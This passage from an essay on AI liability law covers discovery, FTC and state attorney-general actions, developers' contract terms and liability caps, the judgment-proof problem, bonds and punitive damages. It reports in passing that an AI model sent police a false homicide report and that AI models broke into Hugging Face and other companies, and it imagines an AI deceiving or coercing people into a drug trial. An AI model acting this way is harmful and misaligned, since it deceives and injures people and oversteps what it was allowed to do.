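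If ten families have similar claims, the firm still needs to study the model only once. With another $100,000 of work on each family's own facts, the total cost is $2.5 million and the expected fees are $4 million. That is a strong reason for lawyers to bring cases in groups and for courts to coordinate them, as California has done with claims about GPT-4o. Both practices are much less help to someone harmed in an unusual way, who has no other victims to share the cost with.

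### Internal records and independent experts

The best evidence of what a developer knew is usually in its own files. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that secrecy about testing and safety decisions makes it hard to establish who is responsible after an accident. American law has a powerful remedy in discovery, which exposed DuPont. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. But in most cases a claimant must first persuade a judge that the claim is plausible, without having seen the files. Companies can ask the court to keep documents confidential, and the case may settle before the most revealing ones emerge.

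European courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure. The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes this for the products it covers. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

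Another rule in the directive could matter even more for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company proves otherwise. This should help a patient injured by an opaque medical model, but businesses still cannot bring claims under the directive.

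A U.S. House Democrat circulated a draft bill in October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

A family that obtains the files still needs an expert who can explain them to a jury, and Ramakrishnan doubts that one will be easy to find. Former employees of the big laboratories founded many of the leading independent testing organizations, and some probably still own shares in their old employers. These organizations also depend on the laboratories' goodwill for access to new models. University researchers, too, have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. Many experts may therefore prefer not to testify, though none of this shows that they would testify dishonestly. The difficulty of finding experts is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for the malfunction rule,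 which would let a jury infer carelessness without expert evidence.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit suppress evidence or reveal it?

Discovery can only produce records that exist, and the fear of liability gives developers a reason not to create them. Proof that a company knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive not to look for dangers, but regulators can counter it by requiring tests or reports.

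Ramakrishnan considers several ways for legislatures to penalize developers for remaining ignorant of harm they cause. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its executives could be personally liable for failing to hire such investigators. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and a simple calculation supports him.

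Suppose a flaw in a model does $200 million of harm. If the developer never studied the flaw, victims have a 10 percent chance of proving that the model was responsible, so the developer expects to pay $20 million. If there is an internal study for them to find, their chance rises to 50 percent and the expected bill to $100 million. To make ignorance just as costly, the extra penalty would have to satisfy

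0.1 × ($200 million + penalty) = $100 million

which gives a penalty of $800 million, four times the harm. The penalty has to be so large because victims can collect it only if they win, and the missing study makes that unlikely. The example leaves out the best reason to study a flaw, which is to fix it before anyone is hurt. A developer that expects a cheap fix will investigate anyway. The danger is greatest when the remedy would be expensive, such as withdrawing a popular model.

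Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's liability by helping it show that it took care. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation of safety practices could have this effect. This is plausible for a company whose records show that it found problems and dealt with them, but records would probably help little if they showed that the company found a problem and released the model anyway.

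Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in 2022 that economic models of liability tend to miss a benefit of negligence suits. As Ramakrishnan describes their argument, claimants who have to prove fault must investigate a company's precautions and internal debates, and what they find can harm its reputation and prompt regulators to act. Strict liability gives claimants less reason to investigate. Some studies have found that companies fear bad publicity from lawsuits more than the damages, and research on car recalls suggests that private lawsuits helped start some recalls.

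The argument also counts against the malfunction rule, since a family that can win without proving what OpenAI did wrong may not try to find out. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be unfair to make injured people bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He adds that they have good reason to look for fault anyway, because evidence of recklessness can lead to much higher damages. The complaints against OpenAI so far support this second point.

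Lawsuits probably expose what a company has already written down, and the fear of lawsuits probably reduces what it writes down next. Both happened at DuPont. For frontier AI, the loss of new research is the more serious problem, because much of what society needs to know about these models has yet to be discovered. Jacob and Shapira's argument is stronger for older and better-understood harms, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm, where the main question is what the companies knew and did.

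### When public bodies sue instead

Public agencies can enforce general law without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has authority over unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury. Many small losses can add up to a substantial injury, so the agency could act for the 50 million overcharged shoppers.

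The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

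Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC inquiry includes METR, an independent research group that both companies used to analyze incidents with their AI agents. The FTC can therefore question some of the experts that a private claimant would struggle to recruit. In one of the incidents that raised public concern, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. Probably no one could recover much in tort for that, but an agency can investigate without a claimant who has lost money.

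As of early November, the FTC had announced no legal action against either company. The agency usually can't seek a fine for a first violation of its general statute, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for it to recover money for consumers. It would also have to connect its case to consumers, while the summer's break-ins mainly affected companies and government websites. It can't pursue every case, and its leaders were appointed by a president who has resisted calls to slow AI down. Even without legal action, an investigation can be costly, and Anthropic warned investors that this one could bring significant expense and changes to the design of its models.

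On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June, and Texas has brought a similar case.

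These suits avoid some of the worst problems of proof. Arizona accuses OpenAI of concealing how ChatGPT's extreme agreeableness draws people into compulsive use, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, the attorney general does not have to prove that the concealment injured any particular person. States are also repeat players. In the appeals that Songer and colleagues studied, state and local governments had a net advantage of 21.2 points over businesses. But states' resources are limited, and at least six of the eight states had previously hired outside law firms to sue technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*.

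A deception claim also depends on what the company told the public. If a developer advertises its model as safe for teenagers, a state can try to prove that statement false, but a developer that says almost nothing is harder to sue. Deception law could therefore encourage companies to disclose less unless another law requires them to report incidents.

Texas is seeking court orders and financial penalties against OpenAI under the state's general deceptive trade practices law. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* quotes OpenAI's response that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". The Texas law already covers the whole industry, but the attorney general decides whom to sue. Penalties in such cases normally go to the state, so a bereaved family would still need its own lawsuit to get full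 compensation. The family might be able to use any documents that the state's case makes public.

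## What contracts with developers can and cannot control

Contracts are the part of general liability law that the parties write themselves, though in AI the developer usually writes the whole contract. A family that sues a developer may first have to overcome an agreement that one member accepted with a click.

### How the terms divide the risk

A warranty is a promise about how a product will perform, and a disclaimer excludes promises the law would otherwise read into the contract. A liability cap limits what one side can owe the other, however large the loss. An indemnity commits one side to pay if an outsider sues the other. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury, and a class-action waiver requires each customer to bring claims individually.

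Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside most of Europe, ChatGPT comes "as is", with no warranty, and users rely on its answers at their own risk. OpenAI owes nothing for lost profits or lost data. For other losses it owes at most $100 or what the user paid in the past twelve months, whichever is more.

Business customers get a little more protection. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement promises that its services will work largely as its documentation describes. It caps liability at twelve months' fees, except for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and willful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, records the same cap in the version dated January 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also caps liability at twelve months' fees, and expressly applies the cap to claims of negligence and strict product liability.

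Developers' indemnities for businesses are narrow. Anthropic will usually defend a customer sued by a publisher because Claude reproduced part of a novel, and pay any damages, with no cap. It has promised nothing if a patient sues the customer because Claude gave dangerous advice. Google Cloud has separate indemnities for its training data and its models' output, but both concern intellectual property. People who use free versions generally don't get even intellectual property protection, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

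Developers have also written terms for agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for supervising an agent and for what it does on their behalf, including what it buys. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for every action Claude takes for them and require them to cover Anthropic's costs if their use of Claude leads a third party to sue. The table compares these terms with Google's, using ConductAtlas as the source for Google's caps.

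| Terms | Date | Most the developer owes | Who covers outsiders' claims | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | January 2026 | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is more | Only business users indemnify OpenAI | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out; no class actions |
| Anthropic, consumer | October 2025 | $100 or 6 months' payments, whichever is more | The user indemnifies Anthropic | San Francisco courts |
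| Google, consumer | Recorded 2026 | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | Only business users indemnify Google | California courts |
| OpenAI, business | May 2025, reissued January 2026 | 12 months' payments | OpenAI covers intellectual property; the customer covers its own applications and content | Arbitration |
| Anthropic, business | June 2025 | 12 months' fees | Anthropic covers intellectual property; the customer covers its inputs and misuse | Arbitration; no class actions |
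| Google Cloud, business | September 2026 | 12 months' fees | Google covers intellectual property; the customer covers its data and applications | California courts; arbitration in some regions |

OpenAI's consumer terms let users go to small claims court. In other industries, lawyers have responded to class-action waivers by filing thousands of separate arbitrations at once, because the company usually has to pay a fee for each. OpenAI's terms make that tactic less effective. When 25 or more users with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, one arbitrator hears up to 50 of them together for a single set of fees.

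Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025 and found some much stricter than others. Liability caps vary less. ConductAtlas, in *Liability Cap*, counts them on 284 of the 352 platforms it tracks, in AI and elsewhere, so a customer will struggle to find a company without one.

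### Ball's case for contract

Dean Ball, who wrote with Ramakrishnan in favor of regulating developers by company, thinks contracts should play a larger role. He made the case in early 2025 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, beginning with a history of American liability in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*. For a long time, buyers and sellers mostly decided by contract who would bear a loss. In the mid-twentieth century, judges and scholars replaced much of this with strict liability for products, hoping companies would compete on safety.

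Ball thinks the change failed. In his account, most injured people lose, a few win enormous sums, and everyone else faces higher prices and fewer new products. Malpractice insurance rates rose by 30 percent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and towns removed the diving boards from their swimming pools. He also describes a groundskeeper with cancer who won $289 million from the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, a sum that fell to $21 million after appeals. Ball writes that regulators consider Roundup unlikely to cause cancer, but he doesn't mention that the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified its main ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

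Ball's alternative, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, relies on the parties to a contract understanding their own businesses. A florist loses little if an AI agent fails, while a hospital may lose a great deal, so a developer could take on far more of the florist's risk than the hospital's. AI systems acting for each side would estimate the risk and quickly negotiate the terms. Legislatures could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and developers would have to publish basic facts about their models. In return, the law would shield developers from tort claims. Ball accepts that the plan needs a statute and would not suit catastrophes.

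A company that knows what it will receive if an agent fails can insure the rest of its loss, which is an advantage over waiting years for a verdict. But developers' standard terms are very different from Ball's plan. They apply the same formula to a florist and a hospital, and the hospital bears its own extra risk.

### Terms that customers cannot negotiate

The legal scholar Friedrich Kessler described this kind of agreement in *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943). The weaker party can only adhere to terms that the stronger one has written, and can't shop around if the seller has a monopoly or all its competitors use the same clauses. Kessler feared that large companies would use freedom of contract to impose private legislation on their customers. But he also saw that standard terms save the cost of bargaining and help a company calculate its risks, and that the public gains if prices fall as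 a result.

His description fits a ChatGPT user well, and Ball concedes that consumers have little or no power over software terms. Large customers are in a better position. In January 2026 the software company ServiceNow signed its own three-year deal with OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers includes a refund for discontinued services that is missing from its public text. These deals are thin evidence about injuries, since ServiceNow's terms are secret and a refund is a small concession. Still, large and small customers often use the same model, so a safety fix that a hospital bargains for would also protect the florist, though a higher liability cap for the hospital would not.

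Defenders of caps also argue that they keep prices down. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and a failure costs a florist $5,000 and a hospital $5 million. The expected loss is $5 for the florist and $5,000 for the hospital. If there are 99 florists for every hospital, the average is

(99 × $5 + $5,000) / 100 ≈ $55

If a developer had to cover every loss and charged everyone the same price, it would add $55 to each bill, and the florist would help pay for the hospital's risk. With a cap on the developer's liability, the florist bears a $5 risk and the hospital buys its own insurance.

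But a cap also weakens the developer's reason to prevent the failure. Suppose each customer pays $240 a year, damages are capped at the same amount, and a $10 fix would halve the chance of failure. The fix would save the average customer about $27 but save the developer only 12 cents in damages. The developer will still make the fix if customers can see that the agent is safer and will pay more for it. A hospital with its own technical staff might be able to judge that, but a florist probably can't. The argument that caps benefit customers therefore depends on reliable public information about safety, which is why Ball would pair his contracts with disclosure rules and independent testing.

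### Fine print that courts reject

Courts have thrown out one-sided terms in car sales before. In 1955, Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days later, the steering failed and she hit a wall. The fine print on the back of the order form limited the warranty to replacing defective parts and disclaimed every other warranty. The carmakers' trade association had drafted these terms, and its members built more than 90% of American cars, so buyers could hardly get better terms elsewhere.

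In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce the disclaimer and let Helen Henningsen recover even though only her husband had signed the contract. California's Supreme Court went further in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), holding that the limit on liability in a car dealer's sales contract did not affect the dealer's strict liability for a defective car.

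Ball cites *Vandermark* as an example of judges undoing a bargain, and observes that similar disclaimers still protect software companies. The comparison with *Henningsen* is close because AI developers, like the carmakers of that time, use nearly identical liability caps. It is weaker in that a user can often check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, while a car buyer in 1955 could hardly avoid the risk of a steering failure. That difference shrinks when an AI agent acts without waiting for approval.

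California law governs most American users' contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and under it a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or willful wrongdoing. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rule also bars caps on damages for willful injury. Under *Vandermark*, a cap should not stop an injured consumer from bringing a strict products liability claim if the court accepts that the model is a product.

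Courts can also refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable. In California, this requires some unfairness both in how the parties made the agreement, such as take-it-or-leave-it terms or hidden clauses, and in what the term does. The more unfair one is, the less unfair the other has to be. A $100 limit on a claim for a serious injury would be an obvious candidate, but a court would be much less willing to free a large company from a cap that its lawyers had read.

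Unconscionability is a weaker defense against class-action waivers. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the California rule that made most such waivers unconscionable. A court can therefore strike down a liability cap and still require the user to arbitrate individually.

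European consumers have stronger protection. Under a 1993 EU directive on unfair terms, a clause that a consumer could not negotiate does not bind them if it creates a significant imbalance contrary to good faith. The directive's list of suspect clauses includes limits on liability for death or injury. The new Product Liability Directive also bars companies from contracting out of the liability it creates. OpenAI has separate terms for users in most of Europe.

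### People who never signed

A contract generally can't take away the rights of someone who is not a party to it. For much of the nineteenth century, though, a person injured by a product usually could not sue the manufacturer without having a contract with it. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) ended that rule for negligence in New York, and other states followed. Lawfare applies this history to AI.

Ball's readers raised the problem of bystanders in comments on Hyperdimensional's second essay. One, whom another reader called Cullen, argued that the essays mostly missed the central question of what a careless developer owes an injured stranger who, unlike the developer, could not have invested in making the model safer. He added that the terms a stranger would accept depend on who would bear the loss without a contract. A developer that the law already requires to pay must offer something valuable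 in exchange for a release, but it can offer nothing if the law gives the stranger no compensation.

Ball replied that contracts can help with some harm to outsiders, that contract and tort can coexist, and that he suspected harm to truly uninvolved bystanders was fairly rare. He is right that contracts can protect people who never sign them. A developer can forbid dangerous uses, require a customer to have staff check an agent's work, or cut off a customer who ignores its terms. The customer can also promise to compensate outsiders. But outsiders get only the protection the signers choose to provide, and neither signer has much reason to be generous. Since Ball wrote, AI models have broken into Hugging Face and other companies that had no part in the tests, so bystander harm is harder to dismiss. His tort shield would be much easier to defend if it covered only claims by customers.

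### One faulty agent, three claimants

Suppose OpenAI sells an agent that can manage heating systems, and a flaw makes it turn the heat off during a hard frost. Pipes burst in a hotel that built its own heating application on OpenAI's models and paid OpenAI $60,000 over the past year to use them. Pipes also burst in the house of a man using the free version. Water from the hotel floods the shop next door, whose owner has never used AI. All three are in California, and OpenAI's standard terms apply.

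| Claimant | Loss | Most OpenAI would owe if the terms hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | $500,000 in repairs and $1.5 million in lost profits | $60,000 |
| Free user | $20,000 in damage to his house | $100 |
| Shop | $80,000 in ruined stock | $80,000 |

The hotel can't claim its lost profits, and the cap reduces its claim for repairs to $60,000, or 3 percent of its total loss. To recover more, it would have to prove gross negligence or willful misconduct to an arbitrator. The result is less harsh if the hotel has property insurance. The hotel could also have fitted a cheap alarm to warn staff when the temperature fell.

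The homeowner could sue in small claims court, but OpenAI would offer him $100 and point out that he was responsible for supervising the agent. His best reply is that the agent was a defective product, so the cap doesn't apply. If he lived in the EU and the new directive covered the agent, he could claim the full $20,000, whatever the terms said. The directive would not help the hotel or the shop, because they are businesses.

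The shopkeeper can ask a jury for the whole $80,000. But proving negligence could cost more than her stock was worth, so she might do better to sue the hotel for failing to watch its heating. If the flood had only closed the street and kept her customers away, she would probably recover nothing from either, because her loss would be purely financial.

Even if she wins against OpenAI, the hotel may end up paying. The business agreement requires the hotel to cover outsiders' claims related to its application, and the cap doesn't apply to that obligation. The hotel would have a defense, because courts often read such clauses narrowly when a company uses them to make someone else pay for its own negligence. If that defense failed, the hotel would collect $60,000 from OpenAI for its own losses but pay $80,000 for the shop's.

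## Harm larger than the developer can pay for

Courts can refuse to enforce a liability cap in a contract, but they can't make a company pay more than it has. If a model causes a $200 billion disaster and its developer has $5 billion, the victims will never receive most of what they are legally owed. The developer's managers know this in advance, which affects how much they are willing to spend on safety.

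### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages, though some writers reserve the term for defendants with no money at all. A person with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 bill the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could do billions of dollars of damage.

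The utility may spend too little on safety, and may also build the plant when a coal-fired one would have been better for society. Safety rules can correct the underspending more easily than the decision to build, because a company that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk.

People also have less reason to insure against an accident when they have fewer assets to pay for it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

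It is hard to say how much a frontier developer could pay. Most of Anthropic's market value reflects expected future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out. Suppliers and lenders would also have claims on whatever was left.

### Three safety programs

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety program. The table shows the cost of each program plus the expected damage, first for society and then for the developer, which under strict liability would pay no more than its $5 billion.

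| Safety program | Price | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is clearly best for society. If the developer could pay for all the damage, it would choose that program too. But with only $5 billion to lose, it does best with the basic program, which leaves the risk of catastrophe ten times higher.

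Limited assets also make a company indifferent to the size of a disaster once the damage exceeds what it can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer, worth less than $1 trillion, that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it.

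### Does negligence law do better?

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law works better when the harm could exceed what a developer can pay, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. Shavell had made the same point about negligence in general. Under negligence, but not strict liability, a company's lawyers can also tell executives in internal debates that good testing may save the company from bankruptcy if a catastrophe happens.

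The argument holds for the advanced program. If a court would accept that program as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million on it and have no liability. The basic program would cost the developer $60 million on average, including the risk of losing everything. The developer would therefore choose the advanced program and halve the risk of catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan's figures don't support his claim that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program. Even if a court is certain to find the developer negligent, the basic program costs it $60 million on average, so it has no financial reason to spend $200 million on the comprehensive one.

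A court that applied Hand's formula correctly could make things worse. The comprehensive program costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so the formula requires it. A developer with $5 billion would find that standard too expensive to meet and fall back on the basic program, whereas it would have adopted the advanced program if the court had required only that.

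Ganuza and Gomez (2004) prove a general version of this result in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*. When a company can't pay for all the harm it might do, lowering the legal standard can lead it to take more care. The best standard is the ideal level of care or the highest level that the company would find worth meeting, whichever is lower. For Ramakrishnan's developer, that is the level of safety that $60 million can buy.

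Courts would find this hard to apply. They would have to know a developer's finances before deciding what counted as reasonable, and they would be letting poorer companies take greater risks with equally dangerous models. This conflicts with formal equality and would look indefensible to the victims. A regulator could require the comprehensive program, provided it knew which program was best and could check that the developer had adopted it.

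There is also a theoretical objection to the claim that negligence leads to more care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that it leads to less care when care costs money, as testing and security do. Victims can no longer claim money that a company has spent on safety, so a company that might go bankrupt gets its precautions at a discount. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect matters less when accidents are unlikely. In Ramakrishnan's example, the discount on the $10 million basic program is only about $100,000, far too little to change the developer's choice.

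The size of the developer's assets matters much more. With the same three programs, strict liability would lead a developer to choose the comprehensive one if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose. Negligence would do so above $30 billion, if courts required that program. Both figures are less than a fifth of the possible damage, so liability can work well even when a company can't pay for most of it. OpenAI's $130 billion in liquid funds would be more than enough, if other creditors didn't take it first.

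Even a company worth $1 trillion has too little at stake in a disaster that causes more harm than that. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and halves a 1 percent risk of a $10 trillion loss. It would save society $50 billion on average. But it would save the company only $5 billion, because the company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the company would not take it.

### Companies with little left to lose

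The problem gets worse when a developer is already in trouble. After a disaster, years may pass before a court orders the developer to pay. Ramakrishnan warns that the developer may meanwhile "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and is certain to lose a $60 billion lawsuit, so its shares will soon be worthless. It could rush out a new model that has a 20 percent chance of earning $30 billion and a 10 percent chance of causing another $100 billion of harm. If the model succeeds, shareholders keep $20 billion after paying the judgment. If it fails or causes a disaster, they are no worse off. On average, the gamble gains shareholders $4 billion but costs society $4 billion, because the expected harm of $10 billion exceeds the expected earnings of $6 billion.

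Negligence law may make this gamble a little less tempting, because the developer has some chance of winning the first case and reckless behavior in the meantime could turn the jury against it. Ramakrishnan accepts that any form of liability can still create the temptation. He also doubts that the prospect of a government bailout would remove it, because executives could lose their wealth and reputations even if the company survived.

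Research on whether distressed companies gamble is mixed. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, list several studies that found such behavior and several that did not. Even without an earlier accident, a developer that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to computing suppliers could become distressed because its revenue grew more slowly than it expected.

### Bonds for Texas oil producers

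Texas provides unusually direct evidence that companies take more care when they can't escape their debts through bankruptcy. In 2001, the state passed a law that required oil and gas producers to buy a bond covering environmental damage they might be unable to pay for. If a producer didn't pay, the insurer would. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based the bond's price on the producer's finances and safety record.

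From March 2002, the requirement applied to each company when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower (2019) used this timing in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* to separate the rule's effect from other changes in the industry.

Many small producers closed. About 10 percent of companies normally left the industry each year, and the rule raised that share by roughly five percentage points, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28 percent left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7 percent. The small companies that remained produced about 5 percent less.

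The environment benefited. Companies that leave the industry sometimes abandon wells without plugging them, which can pollute land and water. The number of wells abandoned this way fell from about 16 a month to about 3, and the rate of rule violations fell by about 23 percent. Large producers hardly changed their behavior, but they took over most of the lost production and already had better environmental records.

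These results fit Shavell's theory well, but most of the companies were tiny. Four-fifths of Texas producers had annual revenue below about $1 million. A trillion-dollar AI company resembles the large producers because it could pay for a single injury or a broken computer network, unless the harm could run into trillions of dollars.

Texas also shows that a bond requirement can fall short, since bonds covered only one-sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Owners can also sell a well before cleanup is due. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after a sale. An AI developer could likewise sell an aging model to a company with few assets, so a bond would have to stay in force after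 the model was sold.

### Parent companies and polluting plants

A rich company can also make itself partly judgment-proof by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary. The law treats the subsidiary as a separate company, so the parent normally loses only what it invested. For example, a developer could test its most dangerous models through a subsidiary with few assets.

Akey and Appel studied what happened when the U.S. Supreme Court strengthened this separation. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. When a subsidiary went bankrupt, appeals courts in some parts of the country held the parent company liable if the parent could have controlled the plant. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected that test and generally made parents liable as operators only if they had run the plant themselves.

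The ruling changed little for plants in regions where courts already applied a narrow test, so Akey and Appel used those plants as a comparison group. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the comparison group.

These plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their equipment and production processes to prevent pollution, but they did not produce more or hire more workers. The effect on pollution prevention was strongest in subsidiaries closer to insolvency and in companies whose parents were near financial distress. It also appeared mainly where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. The share prices of parents with the most to gain from the case rose by about 1 percent around the time the Court heard it.

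This evidence is more relevant to frontier developers than the Texas study, because many of the parents were large companies. It also shows that the law can weaken deterrence without changing the amount of damages. The effect was modest, perhaps because most subsidiaries could still pay for their own cleanups. But even well-known companies can be unable to pay very large bills. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco, and both filed for bankruptcy and paid only a fraction of those amounts.

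One remedy is to make parent companies liable again, at least for catastrophic harm. This works only if the parent has enough money. A state could also require companies to hold minimum assets before doing dangerous work. Shavell points out that such a rule excludes some companies that should be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant with a 5 percent chance of doing $2 million of damage creates an expected loss of $100,000. A company with $500,000 could easily cover that loss, but a $2 million asset requirement would keep the company from operating the plant.

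Legislatures could instead hold executives personally liable. Ramakrishnan suggests doing so when their company causes a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted. Executives could never pay for the damage, but the risk of losing their savings might make them more careful. The rule would encourage companies to copy one another's best safeguards. But it might also make a developer hesitate to introduce an expensive one, if doing so raised the standard for the whole industry and annoyed its partners.

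### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses so that developers pay while they still can. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers, it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill. The developer can afford to compensate them, but their injuries show that it released a system whose behavior it didn't understand, and a system like that might have done far more harm.

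Weil's formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages is

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected loss from accidents the developer can pay for. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk, compared with other injuries. If the precautions that would have protected this plaintiff would also have greatly reduced the catastrophic risk, the fraction and the award are both high.

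Suppose a model has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $1 billion. It also has a 10 percent chance of causing a $50 million near miss, which makes C<sub>T</sub> $5 million. If the near miss happens and the last fraction is 1, the punitive award is

$1 billion × ($50 million / $5 million) = $10 billion

which is 200 times the victims' actual loss. The award has to be this large because the developer pays it only one time in ten. A 10 percent chance of paying $10 billion costs $1 billion on average, exactly the expected harm from the catastrophe.

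Weil's explanation of the formula is not entirely consistent. He defines C<sub>T</sub> as expected harm but then suggests that a court could estimate it from the harm the system actually did. In this example, that estimate would make C<sub>T</sub> $50 million and the award $1 billion. The developer would then expect to pay only $100 million for a $1 billion risk, so the formula achieves his aim only if C<sub>T</sub> is the expected harm.

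Even the smaller award would probably be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award to a couple with $1 million in compensatory damages. It said that few awards would satisfy due process if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was significantly above single digits. At nine times the loss, the award in the example would be $450 million. The developer would expect to pay $45 million, less than 5 percent of the catastrophic risk it had created.

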